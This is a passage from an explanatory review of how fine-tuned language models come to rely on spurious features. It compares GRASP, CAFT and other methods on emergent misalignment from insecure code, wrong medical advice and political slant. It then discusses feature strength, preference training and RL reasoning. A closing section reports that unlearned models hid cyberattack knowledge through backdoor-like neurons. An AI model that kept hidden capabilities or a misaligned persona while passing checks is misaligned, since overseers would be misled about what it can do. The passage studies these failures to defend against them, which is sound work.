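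Because every nonzero matrix has a largest piece, the calculation returns a direction even when the data contain no spurious feature. In that case the theorem guarantees nothing, and the direction would probably belong to the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard the lack of a guarantee as an advantage and suggest that researchers inspect the direction before removing it. Someone then has to recognise what the direction represents, as the human judges did in SHIFT. In all three of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' datasets, the first singular value was clearly larger than the second. This suggests that one factor dominates but does not show that the factor is spurious.

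### Blocking new reliance on the persona

The method, called GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and save ΔW for each modified matrix.
2. Compute the top pair of directions, u and v, for each matrix, and discard the fine-tuned weights.
3. Fine-tune again from the pretrained model, replacing each gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

For example, if u and v are both (1, 0) and the gradient has rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), the last step changes the first row to (0, 1) and leaves the second unchanged. As a result, uᵀWv, which measures how strongly the matrix connects v to u, stays at its pretrained value. GRASP blocks at most about 1/√r of the task's gradient, where r is the number of pieces in the task, or about a third when there are nine. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* similarly proposes removing dominant singular directions from updates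 to counter simplicity bias, but GRASP fixes one direction per matrix in advance.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, works on activations instead. Researchers find directions in the activations with either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, and identify those linked to the unwanted concept. CAFT then removes the component along those directions during fine-tuning. GRASP leaves the concept in place and tries to prevent new reliance on it, so it should have an advantage when the task itself needs the concept. A model that reviews code for security flaws, for example, may need to represent malicious intent.

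The projection is exact only for plain gradient descent. AdamW, the optimiser that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used, rescales the step for each weight separately, so the update can still move partly along the blocked directions. This effect was small in one model with 196 modified matrices, where the update's alignment with the blocked directions was on average 49 times smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning.

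### Results on insecure code

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment on a model with 32 billion weights. They asked the fine-tuned model eight general questions 100 times each and counted misaligned answers, leaving out incoherent ones. The task was to write vulnerable code, which the pretrained model did 39.9% of the time.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
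|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Projection using a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Projection using a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs, GRASP kept 97% of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning made on the task and produced no misaligned answers. After two epochs, the sparse-autoencoder version of CAFT was still slightly better at the task, so GRASP's lead on both measures depends on the third epoch. Finding no misaligned answers in 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% on these eight questions, and is weak evidence about other questions. The misalignment rate for ordinary fine-tuning also depends heavily on whether incoherent answers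 are counted. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues included them, that rate was 59.1%, while GRASP's was still 0.0%.

The two rows with a labelled direction are the most relevant to persistence. They use the same projection as GRASP, but the direction comes from the difference in activations between aligned and misaligned answers. The persona was nearly gone after one epoch but largely back after two. With p at 1, the persona still lowers the loss, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the model found new directions in which to encode it. In SHIFT, further training on biased data did not bring the gender shortcut back, but only a linear classifier could change. When the whole network can adapt, blocking a shortcut in one place may only delay it. GRASP's directions held, but the test lasted only three epochs.

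### Results on medical advice and political slant

For the other two tasks, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion weights. One dataset contained 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly, confident tone. The other contained 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, and the test was whether the model drifted to the right on topics such as immigration and gun control. The two ablation methods in the table remove GRASP's directions from activations, either during fine-tuning or when the model answers, so the comparison shows how much it matters where the intervention is made.

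| | Medical: misaligned answers | Medical: adherence (0–5) | Reddit: right-leaning answers | Reddit: financial content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 | 45.9% | 0.87 |
| Ablation when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 | 41.6% | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 39.7% | 0.99 |

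Adherence measures how closely the model's medical answers match the intended style of subtly wrong advice, so a high score means that the model learned this style from the dataset. GRASP cut misalignment by about four-fifths without lowering adherence. Ablation during fine-tuning gave higher adherence than GRASP but left more misalignment. The misalignment rates of 2.7%, 1.3% and 0.5% represent only about 20, 10 and 4 of 800 answers. Ablation when answering had the lowest rate, partly because the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 questions, and it also stopped engaging with two-thirds of the medical questions.

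On the Reddit data, GRASP removed a little over half of the political drift. Its 1.9-point lead over ablation when answering is about the size of the sampling error for 600 answers. A more serious problem is that fine-tuning lowered the content scores of the model's financial advice under every method, and GRASP recovered only about a quarter of the loss. By this measure the model never learned the task, so the experiment cannot show that GRASP preserves what fine-tuning teaches.

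### Which of two tied features a model learns

GRASP relies on the spurious feature having a stronger effect on the weights than the task does. Experiments from 2026 on "feature strength" suggest that this varies from feature to feature. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two classes that differed in two ways, such as Spanish passages about code and English passages without code. They then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code to see which difference it had learned, which in this example was the language.

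They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, with the correlation running in each direction. Giving each feature a single strength was enough to predict most results. If features A and B have strengths s_A and s_B, the classifier favours A over B by about s_A − s_B in log-odds. With invented strengths of 6 for language and 2 for code, the difference of 4 means the classifier would follow language with a probability of 98%. For pairs not used to estimate the strengths, they correctly predicted which feature the classifier favoured in 92.4% of cases after fine-tuning and 96.5% for linear probes.

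Language and "leetspeak" (spelling words with digits) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest. This makes it doubtful that an unwanted trait always dominates a task, although sorting passages and generating text may favour different features. If the largest piece of the task were stronger than the trait, GRASP would block part of the task instead of the trait.

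The strengths resemble what Hermann and colleagues call availability, but a feature's strength for a probe correlated only weakly with its strength in fine-tuning. Strength for a probe closely followed how far the feature moved the model's average activations, while strength in fine-tuning followed this much less. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it but hardly moved the probe. A probe on the pretrained model can therefore show that a feature is present without showing whether fine-tuning will make the model rely on it.

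AI agents ran most of these experiments. The researcher in charge expected the overall pattern to hold but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong. In every contest p was 1 during training, so the results show which feature a model picks up, but not whether it would later drop that feature.

### How the training method changes reliance

The training objective can also affect how much a model relies on spurious features. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three methods on synthetic tasks covering mathematics, instructions with constraints and questions about documents, with the degree of spurious correlation set at 10% or 90%. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred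 and one rejected, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad.

Models often did worse at 90%, but not always. The preference-based methods were sometimes more robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context. Two levels are too few to show how harm grows with the correlation. In the Boolean tasks of Qiu and colleagues, that growth was far from linear.

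DPO's loss suggests one possible reason for its robustness. It is a logistic loss on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. The loss does not reward an artefact that appears in both answers, because its contributions largely cancel, but it does reward one that appears mostly in preferred answers, as in the two-score model. Whether DPO helps would then depend on how people collected the pairs.

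*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that some training reduces reliance on spurious features. The experiments used mathematics and logic problems, and either replaced a model's written reasoning with random reasoning or added a hint to it, such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. If a model's answers depend on its reasoning, random reasoning should lower its accuracy and the hint should not. On sums of nine-digit numbers, random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%, while the hint lowered it to 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, random reasoning lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8%, while the hint lowered it only to 97.8%.

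Fu and colleagues tested each model on six datasets and counted how often it showed the ideal pattern, in which only the reasoning matters:

| Models | Datasets with the ideal pattern |
|---|---|
| Five ordinary chat models, on average | 30% |
| Three models trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 50% each |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% |
| QwQ-32B | 83% |

The last two models gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded when an automatic check confirms its answer. Training a model to copy another model's reasoning raised accuracy but did not produce the same change. A model trained this way and an ordinary model built on the same base both showed the ideal pattern on three of six datasets, although the first was 84% accurate and the second 76%.

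The 50% and 83% figures represent three and five datasets, so the gap between them is two datasets. The patterns also depend on whether a change was statistically significant, not on how large it was. DeepSeek-R1's loss of 1.8 points on 500 sums counted as dependence on the hint, while a relative loss of 2.2% for GPT-4 on 204 logic questions did not. A model that solves a problem correctly despite random reasoning also fails to show the ideal pattern, although it may be able to solve the problem without written reasoning.

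Percentages can also mislead. In versions of Mistral-7B, the average relative effect of the hint was 36.9% before fine-tuning, 39.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 19.7% after DPO. The addition task accounts for nearly all of the apparent benefit of preference training. Over the other five datasets, the averages are 24.3%, 27.3% and 23.7%. The effect on addition was 100% before fine-tuning but not statistically significant, presumably because the model got very few sums right to begin with.

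Fu and colleagues tracked reliance on spurious features while training models with 3 billion weights by reinforcement learning for up to 2,000 steps. They compared accuracy on ordinary mathematics questions with accuracy on the same questions after adding irrelevant information, such as values for two letters that play no part in the problem. A model that does well only on the ordinary questions relies on superficial features, while a model that does badly on both has not learned the task. Reliance on spurious features declined during training as the causal pattern improved.

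This is evidence against the view that a language model never gives up a learned shortcut. It is less of a problem for the explanation that shortcuts persist because the loss rewards them, since reinforcement learning changes what is rewarded. Relying on a wrong hint or an irrelevant number earns nothing when only a correct final answer counts. In that respect the procedure is more like retraining the last layer on balanced data than like further training on the original data. The measurements also cover only the model's reliance on these features, so the features could still be present in its representations.

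### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Further training can also hide something from a test without deleting it. Unlearning methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Such knowledge is not a spurious feature, but the problem of telling whether it was removed or only hidden is the same. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

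Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a news report on the study, describes results from a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Under the usual scoring method, the accuracy of the 23 models fell towards chance while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each possible answer. In 14 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

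The methods that scored best on the usual test worked like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity but stayed weak on other text. This added noise that disrupted the answer but left the knowledge in place. Other methods seemed to let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. These methods also damaged the model's handling of unrelated text.

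In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons to their original state brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This is better evidence that the answers were hidden than a probe would be, because the model itself produces them again.

The same could happen with a shortcut. A model that stops following a spurious feature on a balanced test may have learned to suppress the feature near the output, or only in that test's format. Eight questions are a narrow check on whether the persona can resurface in GRASP, which deliberately leaves it in the pretrained weights. However, unlearning trains a model directly to lower a score, and ordinary training on biased data does not, so the 14 models don't show how often shortcuts hide in this way. Shone and Dunlap also did not test whether the surviving knowledge would help anyone carry out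 an attack.
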